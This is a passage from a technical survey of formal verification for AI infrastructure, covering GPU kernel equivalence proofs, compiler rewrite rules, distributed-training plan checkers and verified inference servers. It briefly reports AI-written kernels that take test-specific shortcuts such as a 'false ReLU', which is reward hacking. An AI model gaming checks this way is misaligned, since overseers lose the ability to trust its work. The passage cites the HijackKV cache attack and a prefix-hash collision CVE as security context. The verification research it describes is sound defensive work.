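For 4,096 positive numbers, this guarantees an error of at most about 0.024 percent. The limit is almost useless when large positive and negative numbers cancel. For the four numbers above, it is about 36, although the exact sum is 2, so a kernel that returned 30 would satisfy it. Driscoll and colleagues reject worst-case limits because contrived inputs produce huge errors that reveal little about ordinary use. Engineers could get tighter limits by restricting the inputs, but they would then have to show that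 real models stay within those restrictions.

### How Volta compares two kernels

Driscoll and colleagues designed their tool, Volta, to check equality over the real numbers. It takes the PTX code of a simple kernel and a fast one and uses symbolic execution, running each kernel on symbols instead of actual numbers. It runs each thread in turn up to the next barrier. At the end, each output is a formula in terms of the inputs.

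Consider softmax with two scores, x₀ and x₁, and let m be the larger of them. Volta obtains these formulas for the first weight:

simple kernel: e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

fast kernel: e^(x₀ − m) / (e^(x₀ − m) + e^(x₁ − m))

To compare two fractions, the tool can multiply the numerator of each by the denominator of the other. Here both products come to

e^(2x₀ − m) + e^(x₀ + x₁ − m),

so the kernels are equivalent. In general, Volta expands the formulas into sums of terms, puts the terms in a standard order and compares them.

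This comparison relies on a theorem that the team proved. It concerns sums in which each term is a polynomial multiplied by e to the power of another polynomial, and no two exponents are the same apart from a constant. Such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every multiplying polynomial is zero, because in a suitable direction one exponential eventually outgrows all the others. The other terms cannot cancel it, so its polynomial must be zero, and the same argument applies to the remaining terms. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, could not decide the comparisons for ordinary FlashAttention kernels, even when the researchers gave it the rule that e^x × e^y = e^(x + y).

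Volta also checks for races and deadlocks during the symbolic run. If it finds none, analyzing one order of execution is enough to cover all the others, as in GPUVerify. The team checked the central step of this argument in the proof assistant Agda.

Volta is complete for a class of kernels that the team calls structured CTAs (CTA is NVIDIA's term for a block of threads). This means that if Volta reports that two such kernels differ, their exact results differ for at least one input. The number of threads and the array sizes must be fixed in advance, threads may synchronize only at barriers, and no branch or memory address may depend on the data. The completeness proof also excludes nested exponentials, such as those in a softmax of a softmax.

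Driscoll and colleagues verified fast kernels written by people, language models and a compiler:

| Fast kernels | Origin | Seconds to verify each |
|---|---|---|
| Three sums of 128 numbers | NVIDIA tutorial | Less than 0.01 |
| Six matrix multiplications | Tutorial | 121–129 |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | Published techniques | 158–163 |
| One image convolution | Language model | 46 |
| Three matrix multiplications | Claude Code | 42–53 |
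| Three matrix multiplications | TileLang compiler | 4–79 |

A language model had optimized the convolution over 13 rounds, and the result ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. While verifying it, the researchers discovered that threads can read past the end of an array in shared memory unnoticed. On the GPUs they tried, such reads returned zeros without crashing the program, and NVIDIA's memory checker could miss the fault. Volta reports the fault because future GPUs might behave differently.

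The times in the table are for one block of threads. Volta compares the first block of the simple kernel with the first block of the fast one, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. It could therefore miss a mistake at the far edge of a matrix, where the last blocks often handle incomplete tiles. Engineers could check more blocks, but this would take more time for each block added. Volta also cannot compare kernels that divide the work among blocks differently.

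Other omissions matter more for language models. Volta does not support square roots of data, which normalization layers use to rescale numbers between the steps of a model. It also cannot handle kernels that select the largest values from a list, as mixture-of-experts models do to assign tokens to experts, or kernels in which one warp loads data while another computes. Volta assumes that converting a number to a format with fewer bits does not change it, so a kernel that rounded too early and lost most of its accuracy could still pass.

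### Agents that write annotations

Volta is automatic but applies only to a restricted class of kernels. Verifiers that rely on annotations can handle more varied code, but someone has to write the annotations. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to annotate CUDA code for VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs that tracks permissions much as Kuiper does. If VerCors rejects the annotations, an agent reads the error message and tries again.

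The team tested ProofWright on AI-written kernels for the 100 simplest KernelBench tasks. It proved that 74 of them stay within their arrays and have no data races, provided that callers respect the stated conditions. It averaged about three minutes per kernel. Verification failed in 17 cases because the SMT solver behind VerCors was too unstable. One kernel, for example, added four products in each round of a loop. Its memory accesses were all legal, but verification failed until the researchers removed two of the products. They later verified the full version by manually limiting the facts that the solver could use. In the other nine cases, the agent failed to find suitable annotations or VerCors lacked a necessary feature.

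Experience helped the agent a great deal. It verified nothing when it had no documentation, or when it had only a selection of VerCors documentation, examples and corrected errors. Adding ten worked examples raised the total to 13. The total reached 74 with a guide that the agent wrote itself and updated after each success, adding material such as advice on describing different patterns of memory access.

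ProofWright proved only 14 of the kernels equivalent to their PyTorch versions. In all 14, each thread computes one output independently, as in ReLU. For three more tasks, it verified the first of two kernels but not the second, which adds up the results. Sums and similar operations require invariants about how partial results accumulate, and the agents could not yet express those invariants for VerCors.

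An agent uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove that its description of the kernel is equivalent to the PyTorch version, but a language model then translates this description into annotations, and people have to check the translation. In the paper's example, the agent correctly proves that ReLU equals (x + |x|) / 2, but the printed annotation and kernel both compute x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. This may be only a slip in the printed code, but VerCors could not catch such an error, because the kernel does exactly what the annotation requires.

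Most of ProofWright's mathematical definitions use integers or real numbers, so they do not cover floating-point rounding. VerCors did not support tensor cores at the time of the paper, which excluded most fast matrix multiplications.

### Proofs about 32-bit arithmetic

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) use ordinary programs rather than language models to translate the PyTorch code and the CUDA kernel into Lean, so the same input always gives the same translation. Their proofs are about 32-bit floating-point numbers. VerCors separately checks that the original kernel is free of races and illegal memory accesses.

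The floating-point standard does not require functions such as the exponential to be rounded in one particular way, so the team treats the exponential as an unknown function about which the proof may assume nothing. A kernel for the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), passes because it applies the unknown function to the same number as the specification does and then performs the same addition and division. For another task, GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential. Lean treated this as a different unknown function, so the proof failed, and the model went back to the ordinary exponential.

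Working with floating-point numbers exposes differences that do not exist for real numbers, such as the one between +0 and −0. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that replaced a number with +0 only if it was less than zero. Since −0 is not less than zero, the kernel returned −0 where the specification required +0. The model diagnosed the problem and corrected its kernel. The difference is usually harmless, but 1 divided by −0 gives negative infinity instead of positive infinity.

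A stricter checker can also reject kernels that behave well. For softmax, GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores NaN values, whereas the specification's maximum returns NaN if any input is NaN. Browne and colleagues count this as a real discrepancy. In practice, both versions would probably return NaN for the whole row, because the NaN also enters the sum of exponentials. But a proof that assumes nothing about the exponential cannot establish that e^NaN is NaN.

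The researchers gave both models 30 KernelBench tasks and up to five valid attempts at each. In this table, the first number in each pair is for GPT-5.6 Terra and the second for Claude Opus 5:

| Type of task | Tasks | Proved equivalent | Proved safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions applied to each number separately | 11 | 6 / 11 | 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
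| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 1 / 7 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| Softmax and measures of vector length | 4 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 30 | 18 / 30 | 23 / 23 | 11 / 22 |

The last column counts only kernels that passed both checks in the same attempt. Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for every task, so its remaining failures came from the safety proofs. Each model was run only once, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. All the proof work ran on one workstation without a GPU, and took 14 hours with GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 hours with Claude Opus 5.

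The researchers chose tasks that their translators could handle and did not try to produce fast kernels. This matters most for matrix multiplication. The specification fixes the order in which a kernel adds the products, so a kernel that splits each sum among several threads would fail verification. PyTorch normally passes matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, which may add the products in a different order. The theorem therefore shows that a kernel matches the Lean specification, but not that it returns the same bits as PyTorch.

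The guarantee also depends on the CUDA translator, which turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program, and on the SMT solver, which completes many of the proofs. Browne and colleagues assume that both work correctly. They also assume that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function. This holds if both call the same library on the same GPU, but it may fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU.

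### How much of a production library is within reach

Engineers could verify a substantial part of a production kernel library today if they accept equality over real numbers and check one array size at a time. SentryWard is the best evidence for this, because it handles the current asynchronous kernels that Volta cannot. It verified more than half of the configurations its developers tried, but they chose those configurations themselves, so the proportion may be lower for a whole library.

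Checking one size at a time can be practical. JAX, Google's machine learning framework, already requires fixed array sizes. A team could run an equivalence check whenever it compiled a kernel for a new size, since most checks take seconds or minutes. This would be impractical for a server that had to compile a kernel while a user waited, but the server could use a slower, verified kernel until the check finished.

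Bit-for-bit proofs are realistic for kernels that process each number separately. These kernels are simple but worth verifying, because Zhang and colleagues found that shortcuts like the false ReLU are easiest in them. Kernels that sort data or choose experts still need either individual proofs, like those Koska and colleagues wrote in Lean, or a new implementation in a language such as Kuiper.

The largest gap is numerical accuracy. None of these tools proves a useful error bound for a production matrix multiplication or attention kernel, and the gap grows as AI systems adopt number formats with fewer bits. For now, it is sensible to combine a proof over real numbers with accuracy tests on realistic data. The proof rules out missing steps and test-specific shortcuts for every input, and the tests measure rounding errors, which tend to appear in ordinary runs. Both could still miss an overflow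 that only rare inputs cause.

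## Compilers and programs split across many accelerators

A proof about a kernel's source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly into machine instructions. For an AI model this is a large assumption, because a few lines of PyTorch pass through several translations before they reach the chip. A model too large for one chip needs a further step to divide the work among many accelerators, and a mistake in that step can spoil a training run that appears to be going well.

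### From PyTorch to machine code

PyTorch and JAX programs describe a model as a series of operations on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes. A list of numbers has one axis and a matrix has two. The framework turns the program into a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge is a tensor passed from one operation to the next.

The compiler then applies rewrite rules, which replace parts of the graph with something equivalent but faster. XLA, a compiler that works with JAX, TensorFlow and PyTorch, has an operation that copies a piece of a given length from a tensor, starting at a position the program can compute as it runs. One rule replaces this with a faster operation that copies elements between a fixed start and a fixed end, and that can skip some of them. The replacement is correct only if the two starts are equal, the end minus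 the start equals the length, and the faster operation skips no elements.

The compiler generates kernels from the rewritten graph, often combining several operations in one kernel. The chip maker's compiler then translates the kernels into machine code.

### Compilers that mistranslate

Donaldson's group found 50-odd bugs in OpenCL compilers with CLsmith, a tool adapted from the C compiler tester Csmith. Application developers can't easily work around such bugs, because the driver compiles each kernel on the user's machine, for whatever GPU that machine has.

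Graphics compilers are harder to test. The languages they compile define floating-point precision loosely so that many different GPUs can comply, which means two correct compilers may produce slightly different images. The group's next tool, GraphicsFuzz, therefore compares each compiler only with itself. It takes a program that draws an image and makes random changes that should not affect the result. If the same GPU then draws a clearly different image, the compiler is at fault. The tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver the group tested, which included GPUs from all the major designers.

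Those tests mostly predate today's AI compilers, but in September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults that had degraded responses from its language model, Claude. One was in XLA's compiler for TPUs. Claude's software finds the most probable candidates before it picks the next token, and on TPUs it used a fast, approximate method to find them. For some batch sizes, the compiled code returned the wrong candidates and could omit the most probable token.

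An earlier workaround for a different problem had hidden this fault. The compiler sometimes used 32-bit arithmetic where the code specified 16-bit, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed that problem in their own code and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. This fault appeared or disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic then switched to an exact method. A proof that the source code chose tokens correctly would have remained valid throughout.

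### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is to prove the compiler correct once, as Leroy's group did with CompCert. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, with no further work for its users. In 2024 Amanda Liu and colleagues published a verified compiler for a small tensor language called ATL. XLA and PyTorch's compiler are much larger, and their developers would have to update any correctness proof whenever they changed the compiler.

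The alternative is to check each translation, as CompCert does for some of its optimizations. Developers can then change the compiler freely, provided the checker supports the operations in its output. But every new program needs its own check, and the checker may fail to confirm a correct translation.

Both remedies require an exact definition of the languages involved, which GPU languages have often lacked. For example, the rules for loops and branches in SPIR-V, an intermediate language for GPU programs, were ambiguous and sometimes contradicted what its designers intended. Donaldson's group and engineers at Google built a small formal model of these rules and compared it with the written standard, the test suites and the designers' judgement. The standard now includes the simpler rules that resulted.

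### Proofs of XLA's rewrite rules

*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the first remedy to one part of a compiler. It studied the 175 rewrite rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, which runs whenever XLA compiles a program. XLA's developers had only tested these rules, and had restricted some of them, including one for padding, because the general case was hard to reason about.

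A rule should hold for tensors of every size and every rank (the number of axes), and checking one rank is not enough. The researchers give an example of a false rule that works for lists. The left side keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis, rounded up. The right side keeps every second element along each axis. Both sides then set an element to zero if all its indices are at least 1, counting from 0. For the list (1, 2, 3), the left side keeps (1, 2), the right side keeps (1, 3), and both end up with (1, 0). For a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the results differ:

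left side: (1, 2), (4, 0)

right side: (1, 3), (7, 0)

TensorRight calculates a rank at which it can stop checking. Consider the top-right element of the two results, where the left side has 2 and the right side has 3. This counterexample needs the column axis, because the 2 and the 3 come from different columns. It also needs the row axis, because the element escapes zeroing only by being in row 0. If the tensor had more axes, one could drop them and the two sides would still differ. In general, each condition in a rule can make one axis necessary, and so can each pair of elements that the rule reads from the same tensor. For a rule with m conditions that reads n elements of one tensor, it is therefore enough to check ranks up to

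m + n(n − 1)/2,

or rank 1 if this comes to zero. The false rule has one condition and reads two elements, so checking ranks 1 and 2 is enough to expose it.

At each of these ranks, an SMT solver looks for a position where the two sides could differ. It treats the sizes as unknown integers and the tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, so one proof covers all sizes. Sums are harder because the solver cannot write out a sum of unknown length. The user must suggest how to pair the terms on the two sides, and the solver checks that the pairing is one-to-one and that paired terms are equal.

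Arora and colleagues proved about two thirds of the rules, 108 of them in less than a second each:

| Type of rule | Rules in XLA | Expressed in TensorRight | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
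| Others, such as slicing and padding | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

The layout rules include reshaping, which merges or splits axes and so depends on the order of elements in memory. ATL's proofs cover reshaping, but people had to write them by hand in a proof assistant.

The researchers also proved a more general version of the padding rule. Padding can insert zeros between the elements of an image, and a convolution can spread the elements further apart. If padding puts two zeros between neighbouring elements, the elements are three places apart, and a convolution that doubles all distances then puts them six places apart. XLA's rule did not handle such combinations, but the general rule computes the combined spacing.

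TensorRight's proofs ignore rounding, so they would not have revealed the mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic at Anthropic. They also cover only the rules as the researchers rewrote them in TensorRight's own language, so XLA's original C++ code could still contain mistakes.

### One calculation on two devices

Suppose two devices share the following calculation:

(1, 2, 3, 4) · (5, 6, 7, 8) = 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70

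The first device multiplies the first two pairs of numbers and adds the products to get 17. The second does the same with the other two pairs and gets 53. They then perform an all-reduce, a communication step that adds the partial results and gives every device the total, so both have 70.

If a developer forgets the all-reduce, the first device continues with 17 and the second with 53. The program doesn't crash, because each device still has a number to compute with. If the program performs the all-reduce twice, both devices get 140. The all-reduce can also include the wrong devices. Suppose two more devices are working on another input and have partial results of 10 and 20. An all-reduce over all four gives each of them 100, when the first two should have 70 and the others 30.

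Splitting a single multiplication like this is called tensor parallelism. Large training runs usually combine it with data parallelism, in which groups of devices process different training examples, and pipeline parallelism, in which they hold different layers of the model.

For *TrainVerify* (2025), Lu, Miao and colleagues searched the commit logs and issue reports of three training systems for bugs in how they split work across accelerators. They found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Developers and users took months of discussion to locate one scaling error in Megatron-LM. Comparing a distributed run with a single-device run is an unreliable test because splitting a sum changes its rounding errors. The comparison is also impossible at full scale because no single device could do the training.

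### Checking a training plan against the original model

TrainVerify compares a distributed training plan with the single-device definition of the same model. The plan lists every calculation and communication step that each device performs in one round of training, including the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The tool replaces the numbers in both versions with symbols. For the example above, it has to show that

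a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄)

for all values. Without the all-reduce, the first device has only a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the solver can return numbers for which the two sides differ.

The formulas for a whole model would be too large for any solver, so TrainVerify divides the model into stages. The training framework records how each tensor in the plan relates to the original tensors, for instance that two partial results add up to one original tensor. TrainVerify proves that if these relations hold for a stage's inputs, they also hold for its outputs. Since the outputs of one stage are the inputs of later ones, the proofs combine into a proof for the whole model.

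A single stage can still have millions of variables, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors. This works because most operations repeat one formula. For example, each element of a matrix product is a sum of products, and moving one column to the right in the result means moving one column to the right in the second matrix. Two positions along each axis determine this pattern, much as two points determine a straight line. Lu and colleagues proved that if the plan and the original agree on the shrunken tensors, they also agree at full size. The shrunken sums must keep at least two terms, because otherwise there is no addition to check.

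They verified plans for two families of language models on a 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 |

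Nine hours is short compared with the weeks or months of training that a wrong plan could waste. TrainVerify detected each of 14 real bugs, recreated from the three training systems, in under a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler. In one, a plan could split a long text across devices without splitting the table of word positions to match, so each device numbered its part from the beginning.

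TrainVerify assumes that the single-device definition, the kernels and the communication library are correct. It treats arithmetic as exact and does not check how the software manages memory buffers. It also needs the framework's record of how single-device tensors correspond to parallel ones, so it does not work directly with Megatron-LM, where engineers write the parallel code themselves.

### Faster checks with rewrite rules

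*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a lighter tool called Scalify. It stores both versions of a model in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Rewrite rules progressively merge these groups, and if the two final outputs end up in the same group, the versions are equivalent. When a model repeats the same layer many times, Scalify analyses it once and reuses the result.

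Scalify checked a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a 6-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. This was an easier task than TrainVerify's because the plan covered only inference, on 32 processor cores of Amazon's Trainium chips. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify needs days for a model of this size, but TrainVerify's developers report eight hours on their much larger machine.

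One kind of bug that Scalify detects is incorrect reshaping. Suppose a program processes two texts, A and B, with three tokens each, and stores the results in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. The next step needs one row per text. Cutting the list in half gives two rows of three, which is the right shape, but the rows (A1, B1, A2) and (B2, A3, B3) mix the two texts. Making three rows of two and then swapping rows and columns gives the correct result. Amazon's developers made this kind of mistake in one of their frameworks and took considerable time to find it.

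Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers recreated, and five new ones in Amazon's software. In one of the new bugs, the compiler had introduced inconsistent precision, much as in the Anthropic incident. TrainVerify could not have found this bug, because it treats all numbers as exact. Scalify's guarantee depends on its 25 general rewrite rules, which the team wrote by hand. Scalify may also fail to confirm a correct plan if it lacks a suitable rule.

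*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool meant to avoid the need to write rules by hand. Emerge compares a model's version in the Transformers library, which many developers treat as the reference, with the faster version in the inference server vLLM. It runs both and looks for intermediate results with nearly equal values. From each match it guesses a general rule, such as that cutting a tensor into pieces 512 wide is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces. An SMT solver can prove this rule for tensors 1,536 wide.

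For opaque operations, such as vLLM's fused attention kernel, Emerge only tests the guessed rule on random inputs, so a verdict of "equivalent" can rest partly on testing, which is weaker than a proof. Emerge still detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which developers confirmed.

### The libraries that carry the messages

TrainVerify and Scalify treat an all-reduce as a single step that always works, but it is a complicated program. Devices may pass partial sums around a ring or up and down a tree, and if two devices each wait for the other to send first, they wait forever.

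Researchers have only begun to verify such programs. *VSS Challenge Problem* (2025) presents the all-reduce routines of MPICH, a communication library for supercomputers, as an open challenge for verification tools. *DafnyMPI* (2025) describes a library for writing message-passing programs in Dafny and proving that they never deadlock. The library makes all processes wait at a barrier before every collective step, such as an all-reduce, which keeps these steps from adding deadlocks. Engineers usually design training software to avoid such waits because they leave expensive chips idle. The proof also assumes that the numbers used to label messages can grow without limit.

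NVIDIA's library, NCCL, is more important for AI. *NCCLbpf* (2026) concerns verified execution of the policies that control NCCL's communication, which are a much smaller target than the library itself. It cites a bug report in which an NCCL plugin used memory after freeing it, causing a crash or deadlock.

Rounding creates a further problem when several GPUs share a calculation. *Vosti* (2026) verifies that inference on one GPU is deterministic, but does not yet support more than one. To extend the guarantee, its developers would have to control the order in which an all-reduce adds up the partial results.

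### Millions of lines that keep changing

According to slides by Lu and colleagues, the software for distributed training contains millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA. Even one million lines would be about 115 times the size of seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying one million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. This is a crude estimate, and AI may greatly reduce the effort, but the developers did not write this software to be formally verified.

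The code also changes quickly. PyTorch's developers released four main versions in 2025, from 2.6 to 2.9, whereas re-verifying seL4 after one small change took about a person-year. Lu and colleagues therefore chose to check each training plan instead of verifying the framework. Their tool needs new work only when a model uses an operation it doesn't support, and adding 40 operations took them 32 hours. Zulkifli and colleagues needed two rules and 30 lines of code to support another way of splitting a model.

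The checkers are much smaller than the frameworks. TrainVerify has about 6,000 lines of Python and Scalify about 9,000, which is close to the size of seL4. A bug in either could make it accept a wrong plan, and both rely on large external solvers or rewriting engines. But a team could try to prove a checker correct, since others have already verified programs of that size.

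## The software that serves a language model

An inference server keeps many users' text on the same GPU at once, so a mistake in its bookkeeping can show one user's text to another.

### From request to reply

The server first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage, prefill, it passes these tokens through the model together. The model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses the scores to choose the first token of the reply. In the second stage, decoding, the server appends each new token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

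In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The server therefore stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the cache takes about 131,000 bytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens fills about a gigabyte.

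A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests together. If a server waited for a whole batch to finish, a 10-token reply that shared a batch with a 500-token reply would leave its place empty for 490 steps. Continuous batching avoids this by removing finished requests after every step and letting waiting ones join. The server can also spread a long prompt over several steps so that it doesn't delay other requests.

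Cache memory raises a similar problem, because the length of a reply is unknown in advance. If the server reserved one continuous block for the longest possible reply, most of the block would usually stay empty. A paged cache instead allocates small pages as the text grows, and a table for each request records where its pages are. Operating systems manage memory for ordinary programs in much the same way.

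Many requests also begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. With prefix sharing, the server computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for later requests. This saves enough computation to affect prices. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI charged 90 percent less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models.

### The specification Keystone starts from

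Keystone is a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build formally verified software for serving language models. The UK research agency ARIA began funding it in 2026. Donaldson, one of its leaders, is drawn to this kind of software because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system. All the optimisations above serve the same well-defined calculation of the next token.

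Let F(W, h) be the scores the model's definition assigns to the next token, where W is the weights and h is all the tokens so far. A very simple server would keep only a list of requests and their texts. At each step it would pick any unfinished request, compute F(W, h) from the beginning, choose a token and append it to h. With no batches, pages or shared prefixes, this server would be far too slow for practical use, but a person can check that it is correct.

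The goal is to prove that the fast server refines the simple one. As with seL4, the proof needs a relation R between a detailed state s and a simple state σ:

if R(s, σ) holds and the fast server moves from s to s′, then the simple server can produce the same output in zero or more steps from σ, ending in some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

"Zero or more" is necessary because one step of the fast server may add a token to fifty replies, or process part of a long prompt and output nothing. If the refinement holds, then for every request and every n,

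scores for reply token n = F(W, prompt followed by reply tokens 1 to n − 1).

The right-hand side of this equation does not include other users' requests, so a proof of the equation would also show that no other user's text can affect the scores behind a reply.

### Where the server keeps token 37

Suppose each page of the cache holds 16 tokens, and both tokens and pages count from 0. Since 37 = 2 × 16 + 5, token 37 lies in page 2, slot 5. In general, if T is the request's page table, the location of token p is

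page T[⌊p/16⌋], slot p mod 16,

where ⌊p/16⌋ means p/16 rounded down. Say that Alice's conversation has 40 tokens and her table contains 7, 12 and 90. Her token 37 is then in slot 5 of real page 90. Bob's request begins with the same 32 tokens as Alice's, because both use the same company's chatbot, and continues differently. His table contains 7, 12 and 31. The two requests share pages 7 and 12, and each has its own third page.

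A proof needs the invariant that every cached position maps to exactly one live slot, meaning a slot the server has allocated to this text and filled. Suppose a counting error makes the server release page 90 while Alice is still chatting. The server then gives the page to Carol, who is asking about a medical test, and her tokens overwrite Alice's. The next time the model looks up Alice's token 37, it finds one of Carol's. If Alice asks for a summary, the reply may well mention the test. A proof of memory safety would not rule this out, because page 90 is valid cache memory and the server never reads outside the cache.

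The proof also needs the invariant that two requests share a page only if the page is read-only and their texts are identical from the first token to the end of that page. If Bob could write to a shared page, he would change what the model reads for Alice, so a partly filled page should stay private.

Comparing only the 16 tokens on the page would not be enough either. Suppose Alice's first page contains her diagnosis, and her second page and Bob's both contain the same stock request for a letter to an employer. The keys and values for Alice's second page depend on her first, so they can contain information about the diagnosis. If the server reused them for Bob, his letter could mention it. Some newer caching schemes deliberately reuse text regardless of what came before it. *Vosti* cites a 2026 attack called HijackKV, which used such a scheme to carry an attacker's text into another user's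 request.

Servers usually find matching prefixes by comparing hashes, which are short numbers computed from the text. Two different texts can have the same hash. In vLLM, such a collision could make the server reuse cached values from a different prompt, a flaw listed in NIST's vulnerability database as CVE-2025-25183.

### An engine with a proof

*Vosti*, from Duke University, presents a serving engine with all three optimisations and proves both invariants with Verus. The engine uses hashes only to find candidate pages. It then compares the actual tokens, the page's depth in the text and the preceding page.

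The engine frees memory by deleting old pages, but only those that no request is using and no other page continues from. If page 9 continued the text on page 7, and the engine deleted page 7 and reused it for something else, page 9's link would point to the wrong beginning. The engine also looks up all reusable pages before it lists the ones that the current step will fill, so no request can reuse a page that is still empty.

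The central invariant concerns what the slots contain. For every cached token p of a text h,

contents of p's slot = the keys and values that the model computes from tokens 0 to p of h, starting with an empty cache.

The cache is trivially correct at the start, when it is empty. If a new request reuses a stored prefix, the exact comparison guarantees that the two texts match up to that point, so the stored values are also correct for the new request. The engine computes each new token's values from correct values only, so they are correct too, and it writes them to a slot that no other request is using. By induction, the whole cache is correct after every step, whatever order the requests arrive in.

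The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and its proof has about 65,000, or between four and five lines of proof per line of code. That ratio is similar to CompCert's and far below seL4's. Verus checks the proof in 53 seconds on a 64-core machine.

However, the theorem is weaker than Keystone's goal. The Duke team treated each kernel as an unknown function and proved that the engine always gives the same result as running those kernels on the request alone. They did not prove that the kernels compute the model, and they point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic too. Reaching Keystone's goal would also require proving that each kernel performs the right mathematical operation.

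### When other requests change the result

A server's kernels often choose the order of their floating-point additions according to the size of the batch, so the equation for F can fail in the last digits. The Duke team measured how often this happens by running the same request in different ways and comparing the complete lists of scores bit by bit. They tested vLLM and SGLang, a similar server, in their ordinary modes and in special modes meant to make results repeatable. For the model Gemma 3 4B, the scores matched in this many comparisons:

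| Server and mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt split into parts (of 90) | Decoding against prefill (of 384) | Reused prefix (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, repeatable, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, repeatable, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, repeatable, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
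| SGLang, repeatable, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The repeatable modes did much better with Llama 3.1 8B, where both of vLLM's versions matched every time. *Vosti* stresses that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. But a small difference in the scores can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

One cause was a kernel that used the longest text in the batch to decide whether to hide older tokens from the model. This decision also changed how the kernel divided its work, so one user's long prompt could alter the last digits of another user's scores. The effect is probably too faint to exploit, but strictly speaking it is a flow of information between users, and it would make a bit-for-bit proof fail.

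Vosti avoids such differences by fixing its kernels and their settings in advance for each model. A separate checker compares two runs of the same kernel, one with a full batch and one with a single request, and proves that both apply the same operations to the request's numbers in the same order. The guarantee depends on the Triton compiler, the GPU and the checker all working correctly, and the checker's 17,000 lines of code have not been formally verified. Vosti also assumes, without checking, that certain values never become infinite or NaN.

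With these fixed kernels, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes. It was slower than both servers' ordinary modes, and it processed prompts more slowly than either server. Keystone could avoid the problem by defining F over the real numbers, but that definition ignores rounding.

Even in exact arithmetic, some mixture-of-experts models violate the specification that next-token scores depend only on the weights and the preceding text. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, whether a token reaches its expert can depend on which other requests are in the batch. One would have to either include the other requests in the specification, which would weaken the isolation guarantee, or remove the limit.

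### Choosing a token and answering at all

F only gives scores, so the server still has to choose a token. It normally uses random numbers to do this, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The Duke team made this step provable by treating the state of the random number generator as another input. Two requests with the same prompt and initial state then get the same tokens. This step needs its own proof because errors in it do occur in production. In 2025, a compiler fault affected this part of Claude's software and made it miss the most probable token.

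A server that never replies would also satisfy everything so far, because refinement restricts only the output that the server produces. Guarding against denial of service requires proving at least that no request can crash the server and that every accepted request eventually gets its next token. The first is an ordinary safety property, which tools such as Verus and Kani can express. The second depends on how the scheduler treats long prompts and what it does when the cache is full. Even with both proofs, a token could take an hour to arrive, and proving a definite time limit would require a model of the GPU's speed.

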